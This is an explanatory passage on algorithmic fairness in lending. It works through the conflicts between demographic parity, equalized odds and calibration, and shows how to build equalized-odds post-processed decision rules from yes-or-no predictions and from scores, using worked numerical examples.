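| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | nothing, but selection is no better than chance |
| B | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 43% / 34% | demographic parity |
| C | 10% / 26% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | equal FPR |
| D | 30% / 30% | 45% / 80% | 35% / 35% | equal TPR |

At point A, the bank selects 600 younger applicants, of whom 60 would repay. That is 10 percent, the same rate as random selection would give. At point B, it selects 680, of whom 140 would repay.

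### The criticism of Dutch guidance

Bargh and colleagues work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, but state that their paper does not represent the ministry's view. They apply their result to the *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework of standards for authorities that use risk profiles. By their account, the framework tests for indirect discrimination by checking whether each group's share of the people selected for investigation matches its share of the population. They prove that this test is equivalent to demographic parity, and object that the framework does not explicitly mention error rates.

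They argue that such a test can mislead, because a profile can pass it while wrongly selecting members of one group far more often, as at point C, or fail it while its error rates are equal, as at point B. They raise the same concern about an audit of checks on Dutch student grants and a study of minorities in the criminal justice system, both of which relied on demographic parity. They advise finding out whether base rates differ before interpreting a result.

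The arithmetic is right, but the advice is hard to follow in the cases the framework covers. An authority that investigates only the people its profile selects cannot calculate its error rates, because it doesn't learn the outcomes for everyone else (the selective labels problem). Any base rate it estimates from past investigations may also reflect how it chose whom to investigate. Bargh and colleagues acknowledge that reliable outcome data are often missing.

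They also note that an authority needing to meet both criteria must select people at random. That would ruin a lender, but it is workable for inspections. Random checks find fewer offenders per check, but they provide unbiased base rates, which profiling cannot. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, for a study that the Institute commissioned, Weerts (2026) examines the wider question of what quantitative methods can and cannot contribute to detecting and preventing algorithmic discrimination.

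The proof assumes that both error rates match across groups, that the outcome has only two values, that every equality is exact and that base rates are fixed. Relaxing any of these can remove the conflict, though doing so usually has drawbacks.

### Matching only one error rate

Equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs, is compatible with demographic parity. Suppose the TPR is 80 percent in both groups, while the FPR is 20 percent in group a and 40 percent in group b. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent, the lender accepts 56 percent of each group:

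0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that either half of equalized odds can hold alongside demographic parity in this way. Points C and D in the mortgage example illustrate the two cases.

The rate left free has to absorb the difference. If the TPRs are equal and group b has the lower base rate, then parity requires

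FPR_b − FPR_a = (π_a − π_b) × (TPR − FPR_a) / (1 − π_b).

The lender in the example makes 280 loans to each group of 500. In group a, 240 borrowers repay and 40 default. In group b, 160 repay and 120 default. Applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group, but 43 percent of group b's borrowers default, compared with 14 percent of group a's.

Better prediction does not remove this difference. A lender that could identify every repayer would accept exactly the 300 repayers in group a. To accept 300 people in group b as well, it would have to accept the 200 repayers there and 100 people it knew would default.

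### Outcomes with more than two values

*Classification* notes that the result fails when the outcome can take more than two values. Suppose the lender accepts 10 percent of applicants who would default, 50 percent of those who would repay late and 90 percent of those who would repay on time, regardless of group.

| True outcome | Acceptance rate | Group a | Group b | Accepted in a | Accepted in b |
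|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10% | 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Late repayment | 50% | 300 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Repayment on time | 90% | 100 | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

People with the same outcome have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, so equalized odds holds in its general form, in which Ŷ is independent of A given Y. Demographic parity also holds, because the lender accepts half of each group. The decisions are still informative, and the two groups still have different outcome distributions.

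With two outcomes, a group with a larger share of repayers has a correspondingly smaller share of defaulters, so under equalized odds the lender can equalize the groups' overall acceptance rates only by accepting repayers and defaulters at the same rate. A third outcome allows other solutions. In this example, group b has more people at both extremes and fewer in the middle, so the two groups' overall acceptance rates are equal whenever the acceptance rate for the middle outcome is the average of the rates for the other two.

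The example works because the groups differ in spread. If one group does better than the other, a sensible lender still cannot satisfy both criteria. Suppose the shares who default, repay late and repay punctually are 20, 30 and 50 percent in group a, and 40, 30 and 30 percent in group b. Under equalized odds, demographic parity then requires the lender to accept defaulters and punctual repayers at the same rate. The lender's decisions could be informative only if it treated late payers differently from both, which no lender would want. More generally, if group a is at least as likely as group b to reach every level of repayment, and more likely to reach some, then any rule that satisfies equalized odds and accepts people more often the better they repay will accept a larger share of group a.

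The conflict also returns when the lender records outcomes less finely. If the lender in the table counts late and punctual repayment together as Y = 1, the base rates are 80 and 60 percent. The FPR is still 10 percent in both groups, but the TPR is 60 percent in group a and 77 percent in group b. Whether the same decisions satisfy equalized odds therefore depends on how the lender defines the outcome.

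### Allowing some slack

Let δ be the largest gap allowed in acceptance rates, and let ε be the largest gap allowed in the TPR and in the FPR. Without assuming that any rates match, the acceptance gap equals

(π_a − π_b)(TPR_a − FPR_a) + π_b(TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − π_b)(FPR_a − FPR_b).

The last two terms together are a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, so their sum cannot exceed ε in size. The whole expression cannot exceed δ. The first term is therefore at most δ + ε in size, and dividing by the difference in base rates gives

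|TPR_a − FPR_a| ≤ (δ + ε) / |π_a − π_b|.

Swapping the groups gives the same limit for group b. The difference between TPR and FPR measures how well decisions separate repayers from defaulters. It is 0 for chance and 100 points for a perfect predictor. The table shows the largest difference the limit allows when δ and ε are equal.

| Difference in base rates | Slack of 1 point | Slack of 5 points | Slack of 10 points |
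|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 points | no limit | no limit |
| 10 points | 20 points | no limit | no limit |
| 20 points | 10 points | 50 points | no limit |
| 40 points | 5 points | 25 points | 50 points |

The conflict is severe when tolerances are strict and base rates differ widely, and can be negligible otherwise. If base rates differ by 2 percentage points, a rule with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups satisfies equalized odds exactly and leaves an acceptance gap of 1.2 percentage points. Most audits would be too small to detect that gap.

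The limit is attainable. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent, let group a have a TPR of 75 percent and an FPR of 25 percent, and let group b have rates of 80 and 30 percent. The lender accepts 55 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b, so all three gaps are 5 points, and the separation is 50 points in both groups. The four-valued score from the earlier example can produce these rates if the lender decides some applications by random draw. The decisions are right 75 percent of the time in group a and 74 percent in group b, well above the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. The common threshold of 0.5 gives 77.6 and 81.6 percent, so most of the loss in accuracy is in group b.

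Tolerances based on ratios behave differently. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent, a decision with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups narrowly fails the 80 percent rule, because the ratio of acceptance rates is 44/56, or 0.79. Raising the FPR to 25 percent in both groups gives acceptance rates of 58 and 47 percent and a ratio of 0.81, which passes. With these base rates, a decision that satisfies equalized odds exactly passes the 80 percent rule whenever its FPR is at least two sevenths of its TPR. A lender could therefore go from failing to passing just by lending to more people who will default.

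### Base rates that respond to the rule

Base rates may change if people know how an institution will judge them. Somerstep and colleagues study an employer whose hiring policy affects how much workers invest in their skills, at a cost that depends on their group. They show that an employer with enough flexibility can steer both groups towards the same level of productivity, so that demographic parity, equalized odds and the calibration condition can all hold in the long run.

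Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, make the mechanism explicit. Each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying a tax, and compliance is the true outcome Y = 1. Complying has a private cost c, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. A favourable decision is worth s, which the authors call the stakes. Since complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR, a person complies if

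c ≤ s × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs fall below this limit. An institution can therefore first equalize error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, then set different stakes for each group until their base rates match.

In one of their examples, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 in the first group and on 1 in the second. Without incentives, 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second comply. If the TPR is 80 percent and the FPR 20 percent, stakes of about 1.7 for the second group and none for the first bring compliance to 50 percent in both groups. Stakes of about 3.3 for the second group and 1.7 for the first would bring it to 84 percent in both. Either way, the same favourable decision is worth more to someone in the second group.

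Penn and Patty prove that equal stakes cannot produce the same compliance rate in both groups if one group's costs are higher throughout. Equal stakes can do so if the two cost distributions cross, but only at the compliance rate where they cross. In another example, that rate is 16 percent, and reaching it means punishing compliance in groups where 50 and 84 percent would otherwise have complied.

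Their theorem covers equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires accepted people to have the same success rate in every group. It does not cover demographic parity, but their construction equalizes both error rates and base rates, so acceptance rates must match as well. This is consistent with the proof, which allows demographic parity and equalized odds to hold together when base rates are equal. A lottery could not produce this result because its TPR equals its FPR, which leaves people with no incentive to comply.

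This solution works only where people can change the outcome and know the rule in advance. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses, and a borrower who defaults after an unforeseeable layoff did not choose to either. Somerstep and colleagues consider only the eventual steady state. Until base rates converge, a lender faces the original conflict with each new set of applicants.

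### The better-known conflict with calibration

"The impossibility of fairness" usually refers to a different result, the conflict between equal error rates and calibration or predictive parity. This result became prominent through the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in which demographic parity was not at issue. ProPublica objected to the tool's unequal error rates, and Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

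Both findings could be true because they measure different things. In lending terms, the share of accepted people who repay, known as the positive predictive value or PPV, is

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

If both groups have a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 86 percent at a base rate of 60 percent and 73 percent at a base rate of 40 percent. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that, when base rates differ, an imperfect decision rule cannot have both equal error rates and equal PPVs across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. If a score is calibrated in each group, and the groups have the same average score both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0, then either base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

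*Classification* trains a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness requirement, and finds it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A model trained this way is therefore likely to start out roughly calibrated and to violate equalized odds.

When base rates differ, equalized odds generally conflicts with both demographic parity and predictive parity, but each conflict has an exception. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity but breaks demographic parity. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity, but it breaks predictive parity because its borrowers repay at their groups' different base rates.

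*Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) measures violations of all three criteria as mutual information, so that they can be compared. For calibration it uses sufficiency, which requires accepted applicants to have the same repayment rate in every group, and refused applicants likewise. If equalized odds holds exactly, the chain rule of information theory implies that the violations of demographic parity and sufficiency add up to the information that group membership gives about repayment. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent in equally large groups, that total is 0.029 bits.

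| Rule satisfying equalized odds | Accepted, a / b | PPV, a / b | Parity violation | Sufficiency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 0.029 bits | 0 |
| TPR 80%, FPR 20% | 56% / 44% | 86% / 73% | 0.010 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Lottery for half the places | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.029 bits |

Unlike the other pairs, demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold for an informative decision that still accepts some defaulters. Garg and colleagues show that the groups' TPRs must then be inversely proportional to their base rates. A lender could accept 30 percent of each group and have 80 percent of its borrowers in each group repay, but it would accept only 40 percent of the people who would repay in group a, against 60 percent in group b. Full sufficiency still fails, because the people the lender refused would repay at different rates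 in the two groups.

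## Deriving an equalized-odds predictor from a yes-or-no prediction

A lender that wants equalized odds could train a new model with that requirement built in. Hardt and colleagues instead keep the existing model and adjust its decisions, an approach called post-processing. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) notes that this is attractive when cost, delay or governance rules make retraining difficult, as they often do in credit, hiring and healthcare. Researchers still use the 2016 method. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared ways of correcting models trained on synthetic records with a formal privacy guarantee, and found that the 2016 method behaved much the same however strict the guarantee was.

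In the simplest case, the model gives the lender only a yes or a no. This might happen if the lender buys predictions from an outside company that does not share its scores.

### What the lender needs to know

Ỹ ("Y-tilde") denotes the adjusted decision. Hardt and colleagues call Ỹ a derived predictor if it depends only on the model's output, the sensitive attribute and, where needed, a random draw. Two applicants from the same group with the same prediction therefore have the same chance of a loan, whatever else their applications contain.

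To build such a rule, the lender needs the joint distribution of the prediction, the group and the true outcome, or how often each combination occurs. To apply it to a new applicant, the lender needs only the applicant's prediction and group. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) call these steps the training phase and the test phase in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*.

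With two groups, the joint distribution consists of eight numbers. Hardt and colleagues treat them as known, arguing that a lender can estimate so few numbers very accurately if the groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. But the sample must include outcomes for people the model would refuse, which a lender's own loan book doesn't contain.

Here are the eight numbers for a fictitious sample of 1,200 applicants, 600 from each group. The base rates are again 60 and 40 percent, but the predictions come from a different model.

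| Model's prediction | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment (Ŷ = 1) | 216 | 24 | 192 | 108 |
| Default (Ŷ = 0) | 144 | 216 | 48 | 252 |
| Total | 360 | 240 | 240 | 360 |

If the lender follows the predictions, group a has an FPR of 10 percent and a TPR of 60 percent, and group b has an FPR of 30 percent and a TPR of 80 percent. The model predicts repayment too rarely for group a, too often for group b, or both. The lender accepts 40 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b, although members of group a repay more often.

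### Four probabilities describe every rule

The prediction and the group each take two values, so the lender can tell apart only four kinds of applicant. A derived predictor assigns an acceptance probability to each kind. Within a group, let u be the probability of accepting an applicant who is predicted to repay, and let v be the probability of accepting one who is predicted to default. Setting u = 1 and v = 0 reproduces the original prediction.

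The new error rates are weighted averages of u and v. Among a group's repayers, a share equal to the old TPR have a favourable prediction and get a loan with probability u, while the rest get one with probability v. The same reasoning applies to defaulters, so

new TPR = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR).

Chen (2021) derives these formulas step by step in the lecture notes *Algorithmic fairness*. The formulas rely on u and v being the same for repayers and defaulters. They must be the same because the lender doesn't know the outcome when it decides, and the only information it may use about an applicant is the prediction and the group.

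### Why the reachable points fill a quadrilateral

If u and v are each 0 or 1, the lender has four possible rules for a group. Each rule gives a point (FPR, TPR) on the ROC plot.

| Rule | u | v | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Follow the prediction | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| Reverse the prediction | 0 | 1 | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) |
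| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Any other choice of u and v amounts to picking one of these rules at random for each applicant. The lender follows the prediction with probability u(1 − v), reverses it with probability v(1 − u), accepts regardless of the prediction with probability uv, and refuses regardless with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). The resulting rates are an average of the four points, weighted by those probabilities. Such an average always lies within the quadrilateral with those points as corners, so no derived predictor can give a group rates outside it.

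Every point inside is also within reach. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

new TPR − new FPR = (u − v) × (TPR − FPR).

Given a target point, the lender divides to find u − v, and then gets v from

v = new FPR − (u − v) × FPR.

For a target inside the quadrilateral, u and v are both between 0 and 1. Chen notes that the solution is unique unless TPR = FPR. When TPR = FPR, the prediction gives no information about repayment within the group, and the quadrilateral collapses onto the diagonal.

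Post-processing also can't add information to a lender's prediction, though it can discard some. The distance between the TPR and the FPR can't grow, because the subtraction formula multiplies it by u − v, which lies between −1 and 1.

### Choosing one point for both groups

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so the lender must choose a point that lies in both quadrilaterals. In the example, the upper edge of group a's quadrilateral runs from (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1), and one edge of group b's runs from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.8). Group a's edge follows TPR = 0.6 + (4/9) × (FPR − 0.1), and group b's follows TPR = (8/3) × FPR. The edges cross where the FPR is 0.25 and the TPR is 2/3.

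The overlap is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.25, 0.667), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.333). Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that an overlap away from the diagonal always exists if the prediction is informative, though their proof requires it to be informative within every group. A model that predicted repayment for all of group a and default for all of group b would be somewhat informative overall, because the base rates differ, but the lender could derive only lotteries from it.

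Tang and Zhang also observe that the common point is no better than the worst group's starting point, and often worse. Here the TPR exceeds the FPR by 50 percentage points in both groups before the adjustment, but by only 41.7 at the best common point. The lender loses some of the model's ability to separate repayers from defaulters, even though that ability was equal in the two groups, because the model errs in a different direction in each group.

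The lender can avoid random draws only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone. It has four fixed rules for each group, which makes 16 combinations, and only those two satisfy equalized odds. Tang and Zhang show that fixed rules that use all the features face the same difficulty. Such a rule satisfies equalized odds only if it happens to accept the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. Real data generally won't meet this condition.

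### The linear program

Many points in the overlap satisfy equalized odds, including useless ones, so the lender looks for the one with the smallest expected loss. If w is a group's share of all applicants and π is its base rate, the group contributes

w × [π × C_FN × (1 − new TPR) + (1 − π) × C_FP × new FPR]

to the loss per applicant, where C_FN is the cost of refusing a repayer and C_FP the cost of accepting a defaulter. The new rates are linear in u and v, and so is the total. Minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves almost instantly at this size.

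Suppose both mistakes cost the same, so that the lender only wants to make as few as possible. Awasthi and colleagues write the program for this case using joint probabilities, and with the counts in the example it becomes:

minimize 600 − 192u_a + 72v_a − 84u_b + 204v_b

subject to

0.6u_a + 0.4v_a = 0.8u_b + 0.2v_b (equal TPR)

0.1u_a + 0.9v_a = 0.3u_b + 0.7v_b (equal FPR)

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

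The goal is to minimize the number of wrong decisions. Refusing everyone would produce 600 wrong decisions, one for each person who would repay. Accepting the 240 people in group a with favourable predictions corrects 216 of those mistakes and makes 24 new ones, so their coefficient is 24 − 216 = −192. The other coefficients are calculated the same way.

Hardt and colleagues make a small error in their proof of linearity. They assume that the chance that the lender keeps a prediction doesn't depend on what the prediction was, which is usually false for the rules that the program finds. Their result is still correct, and Chen proves it by handling each combination of prediction and group separately.

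A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, and here the corners are those of the overlap. Refusing everyone and accepting everyone each give 600 errors, the corner at (0.75, 0.333) gives 850, and the corner at (0.25, 0.667) gives the fewest, 350. For this best corner, the formulas give u_a = 1 and v_a = 1/6 in group a, and u_b = 5/6 and v_b = 0 in group b. The lender therefore accepts one sixth of the people in group a who the model predicts will default, and refuses one sixth of the people in group b who it predicts will repay.

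| | Group a, before | Group a, after | Group b, before | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 216 | 240 | 192 | 160 |
| Accepted, would default | 24 | 60 | 108 | 90 |
| TPR | 60% | 66.7% | 80% | 66.7% |
| FPR | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 50% | 50% | 41.7% |
| Wrong decisions | 28% | 30% | 26% | 28.3% |

Overall, the share of wrong decisions rises from 27.0 to 29.2 percent, and it rises in both groups.

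Group b's acceptance rate was 10 points above group a's and is now 8.3 points below it. The formula for the acceptance gap under equalized odds requires this reversal, because group a has the higher base rate. Accepting the extra 60 people in group a would alone have brought both groups to 50 percent. With these predictions, that is also the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity, with 336 errors. Refusing 50 people in group b as well puts that group behind.

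### How the answer depends on the objective

The cheapest corner depends on the relative costs of the two errors. In the example, it is (0.25, 0.667) as long as a bad loan costs between 4/9 and 8/3 times as much as a missed good one. Below that range, the cheapest way to equalize the odds is to accept everyone, and above it, the cheapest way is to refuse everyone. At a ratio of exactly 8/3, every point on the edge between (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.667) costs the same. For the lender that Hardt and colleagues studied, a bad loan was about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one, so that lender would refuse everyone if this were its only model.

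Awasthi and colleagues describe another kind of tie. When half of all applicants would repay and both mistakes cost the same, adding one constant to all four probabilities leaves the number of errors unchanged and the rates equal. The constant must keep every probability between 0 and 1, so no nonzero constant works in the example, where u_a is 1 and v_b is 0.

Published software doesn't always minimize the quantity in the paper. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), part of a toolkit for auditing and correcting models, uses the same four probabilities and two equations, but it minimizes the sum of FPR minus TPR over the two groups, without weighting by base rates or group sizes. Minimizing this sum gives the most accurate rule when half of all applicants would repay, as in the example, but may not otherwise.

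Suppose the base rates were 30 and 10 percent instead, with the same starting error rates. Refusing everyone would then be wrong 20 percent of the time, and the rule at (0.25, 0.667) would be wrong 26.7 percent of the time. The program in the paper would refuse everyone if set to minimize errors, whereas IBM's code would keep the informative rule. Many lenders would prefer IBM's answer, but they would do better to specify the real cost of each kind of error than to rely on an objective that ignores how many people repay.

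### Other criteria with the same four probabilities

Dropping the equation for the FPR turns the program into one for equal opportunity. Under its solution, the lender leaves group a's predictions unchanged and refuses a quarter of group b's predicted repayers, which lowers group b's TPR to 60 percent, the same as group a's. The lender makes 345 errors, or 28.75 percent, slightly fewer than under equalized odds. But 75 people in group b, 48 of whom would have repaid, lose a loan, and nobody in group a gains one.

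This result is awkward for a criterion that appeals because it protects people who would repay. The equation only requires the two rates to match, and here lowering group b's rate leads to fewer errors than raising group a's. The lender could instead raise group a's TPR to 80 percent by accepting half of that group's predicted defaulters, which would make 360 errors in total. To get that outcome from the program, the lender would have to add a condition that group b's TPR may not fall.

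Each group beyond the second adds two probabilities and two equations. The common point must lie in every group's quadrilateral, so adding a group can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it.

Predictive parity doesn't fit a linear program directly, because the repayment rate among accepted people is a ratio. Jiang and Dobriban fix a value for the common rate, which makes the condition linear, then solve the program again for other values to find the best one.

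### Acceptance and refusal by lot

Under the adjusted rule, the lender decides some applications at random. In group a, it randomly picks 60 of the 360 people the model predicts will default and gives them loans. Of those 60, on average 24 will repay and 36 will default. In group b, it randomly picks 50 of the 300 people the model predicts will repay and refuses them, although about 32 of them would have repaid. The people it picks have the same group and prediction as others it doesn't pick.

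The draw changes 110 decisions, or 9.2 percent, but it applies to 55 percent of applicants, namely all 360 predicted defaulters in group a and all 300 predicted repayers in group b. For group a's predicted repayers and group b's predicted defaulters, the decision is certain once the model has made its prediction.

Jiang and Dobriban give another way to carry out such a rule, with the same acceptance probabilities. The lender picks one sixth of each group at random. Whatever the model predicted, it accepts everyone it picked from group a and refuses everyone it picked from group b. It follows the model for all other applicants.

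The exchange also increases the lender's risk. The people who gain loans in group a have a 40 percent chance of repaying, while those who lose them in group b have a 64 percent chance. A lender with only a yes-or-no prediction has to choose these people at random. Without a score, it can't tell which of group a's predicted defaulters are most likely to repay, or which of group b's predicted repayers are least likely to.

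Programs differ in how they make the draw. Awasthi and colleagues describe tossing a biased coin for each applicant, so the number of changed decisions varies from one batch to the next. IBM's code shuffles the people in each group who received the same prediction, then changes the predictions for a fixed share from the top of the list. An optional setting makes the shuffle repeatable. *Equalized Odds Debiasing*, the documentation of a similar tool for the programming language R, also describes flipping a random subset of predictions.

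The shuffle can fail on short lists because IBM's code rounds the number of changes down. If one sixth of the decisions should change, the code changes none in a list of five people. A lender that ran the code on each application as it arrived would never change a decision in this example, and its error rates would stay as unequal as they were. Coin tosses work for single applications, but the lender has to make sure that nobody can keep reapplying until a toss gives them the decision they want.

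## Deriving an equalized-odds predictor from a score

A lender with only yes-or-no predictions has to choose at random whose decisions to change to achieve equalized odds. If the lender has a score that ranks the people in each group, it can make much of the correction by moving each group's threshold and use random draws only for the rest.

How much a score helps depends on the data. In the first lending example, if the lender keeps the decisions from its common threshold of 0.5 but discards the scores, its best equalized-odds rule has an FPR of 34 percent and a TPR of 79 percent in both groups, and 27.5 percent of its decisions are wrong. With the four score values, it can choose an FPR of 10 percent and a TPR of 60 percent, which lowers the error rate to 25 percent. In group a, a fixed threshold that accepts only people who score 0.9 gives these rates.

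### From two ROC curves to one common point

Hardt and colleagues start from each group's ROC curve. As a smaller, fictitious example, suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group, that 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b would repay, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The score sorts group a into four bands and group b into only two.

| Group and score band | Would repay | Would default | FPR if accepted down to this band | TPR if accepted down to this band |
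|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, top | 300 | 40 | 10% | 50% |
| a, upper middle | 150 | 40 | 20% | 75% |
| a, lower middle | 90 | 120 | 50% | 90% |
| a, bottom | 60 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| b, upper | 280 | 180 | 30% | 70% |
| b, lower | 120 | 420 | 100% | 100% |

As (FPR, TPR) pairs, group a's points are (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.9), and group b has one point, (0.3, 0.7). Both groups also have the end points (0, 0) and (1, 1).

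The next step is to take the convex hull of each curve, the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. Choosing between thresholds at random averages their error rates, just as random choice does for rules based on a yes-or-no prediction, so the lender can reach the whole hull, including points above any dent in the curve. Hardt and colleagues ignore everything below the diagonal, since decisions there are worse than chance.

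Equalized odds requires a point in both hulls. At each FPR, the highest TPR that both groups can reach is the lower of the two hulls' upper edges. Here group b's hull lies entirely inside group a's, so group b sets the limit everywhere. The edges can also cross, as in the first lending example, where group a sets the limit up to an FPR of 52 percent and group b sets it beyond that. Which group the score serves worse then depends on how freely the lender lends.

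The lender then picks the cheapest point on this shared upper edge. Both groups will have the same FPR and TPR, so the size and base rate of each group matter only through the overall shares of repayers and defaulters. The expected loss per applicant is

P(Y = 0) × C_FP × FPR + P(Y = 1) × C_FN × (1 − TPR).

Hardt and colleagues omit P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1) from this formula in both their paper and its shorter conference version. Their formula gives the right answer if half of all applicants would repay, or if the two costs are already weighted by these probabilities. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) include both probabilities in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*.

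Leaving out the base rates can change the decision. Suppose that 80 percent of applicants would repay and that a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. At (0.3, 0.7), the weighted loss is 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.48 per applicant, against 0.8 for refusing everyone. Without the base rates, the losses are 1.5 and 1, so the lender would refuse everyone and lose 0.8 per applicant instead of 0.48.

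In the running example, half of all applicants would repay and the costs are equal, so the target slope is 1. The shared edge has a slope of 7/3 up to (0.3, 0.7) and 3/7 after it, so that corner is the best point. It remains the best as long as a bad loan costs between 3/7 and 7/3 times as much as a missed good one. The bank that gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default is exactly at the upper limit. It would break even at this point, as it would by lending to nobody.

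### Reaching the point with a coin flip

Group b reaches (0.3, 0.7) with a fixed threshold between its two bands. Group a's hull extends beyond that point, so the lender has to make its decisions about group a less accurate. The point lies halfway between (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), the results of a strict threshold that accepts only the top band and a lenient one that refuses only the bottom band. Using each of them half the time gives

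0.5 × (0.1, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5, 0.9) = (0.3, 0.7).

This is a randomized threshold. Everyone above the strict threshold gets a loan, nobody below the lenient one does, and a coin flip decides for each of the 400 people in between. On average, 120 of the 240 repayers and 80 of the 160 defaulters in the two middle bands get loans.

| | Group a, before | Group a, after | Group b, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
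| Accepted, would repay | 450 | 420 | 280 |
| Accepted, would default | 80 | 120 | 180 |
| TPR | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions | 23% | 30% | 30% |

The "before" figures use each group's most accurate threshold. Equalizing the rates raises group a's error from 23 to 30 percent, while the same people in group b get loans as before. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that implements the method, warns about this "leveling down", the philosophers' term for making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

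### Finding the cheapest point by ternary search

With so few thresholds, the lender can check every corner. A score with thousands of values produces an almost smooth edge, and for such scores Hardt and colleagues suggest ternary search, which finds the lowest point of a function that first falls and then rises.

The loss along the shared edge has that shape. The upper edge of each hull gets flatter from left to right, and so does the curve that follows whichever edge is lower at each point. Each equal step to the right therefore admits the same number of additional defaulters but fewer and fewer additional repayers. Moving right reduces the loss until the harm from the additional defaulters outweighs the benefit from the additional repayers, and then increases it.

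Ternary search compares the loss one third and two thirds of the way along the interval and discards the outer third next to the worse result. In the example, it first compares FPRs of 33 and 67 percent, where the best available rules get 31.0 and 40.5 percent of decisions wrong. It drops everything above 67 percent, because the loss is already rising there. It then compares 22 and 44 percent, finds error rates of 35.2 and 34.1 percent, and drops everything below 22 percent. The remaining interval still contains the optimum at 30 percent. Each round keeps two thirds of the interval, so 18 rounds are enough to locate the best FPR to within a tenth of a percentage point.

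Current software mostly uses other methods. Any finite dataset gives a curve with finitely many corners, and Jiang and Dobriban point out that this makes the task a linear program again. *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, a worked example from the Python package error-parity, applies this approach to four groups in US census income data. Only 6 to 11 percent of the points on each ROC curve were corners of the hull, and the solver needed less than half a millisecond. The resulting rates were not exactly equal across groups, with TPRs of 65 or 70 percent and FPRs between 10 and 15 percent. Fairlearn has a grid-size setting, 1,000 by default, which suggests that it compares evenly spaced points.

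### When fixed thresholds are enough

A fixed threshold puts a group at a point on its own ROC curve. If each group has one fixed threshold, equalized odds can hold only where all the curves meet. In the example, the two groups' curves meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the only fixed thresholds that satisfy equalized odds are those that refuse everyone or accept everyone. Both have an error rate of 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for the rule with the coin flip.

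Hardt and colleagues note that even where two curves cross, the crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. A third group makes things harder because its curve would have to pass through the same point. Fixed thresholds always suffice only if the groups' curves coincide. This happens, for instance, if a score would satisfy equalized odds except for a constant bonus for one group, which the lender can offset by raising that group's threshold.

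Tang and Zhang compared fixed and random decisions in a small experiment. Their original model was 71 percent accurate. A fixed rule tuned to violate equalized odds as little as possible was 55 percent accurate, and a random one was 54 percent accurate but came much closer to equal error rates.

Equal opportunity is easier because the groups need only the same TPR, so their points on the ROC plot can lie anywhere along the same horizontal line. If a score has no gaps and no ties, its ROC curve is continuous and passes through every TPR between 0 and 100 percent. The lender can then pick a TPR and find a fixed threshold for each group that produces it. If a group's curve has no dents, no lottery could give that group a lower FPR at the same TPR. The lender can also use ternary search to find the best common TPR, since the cost rises ever faster on either side of the optimum.

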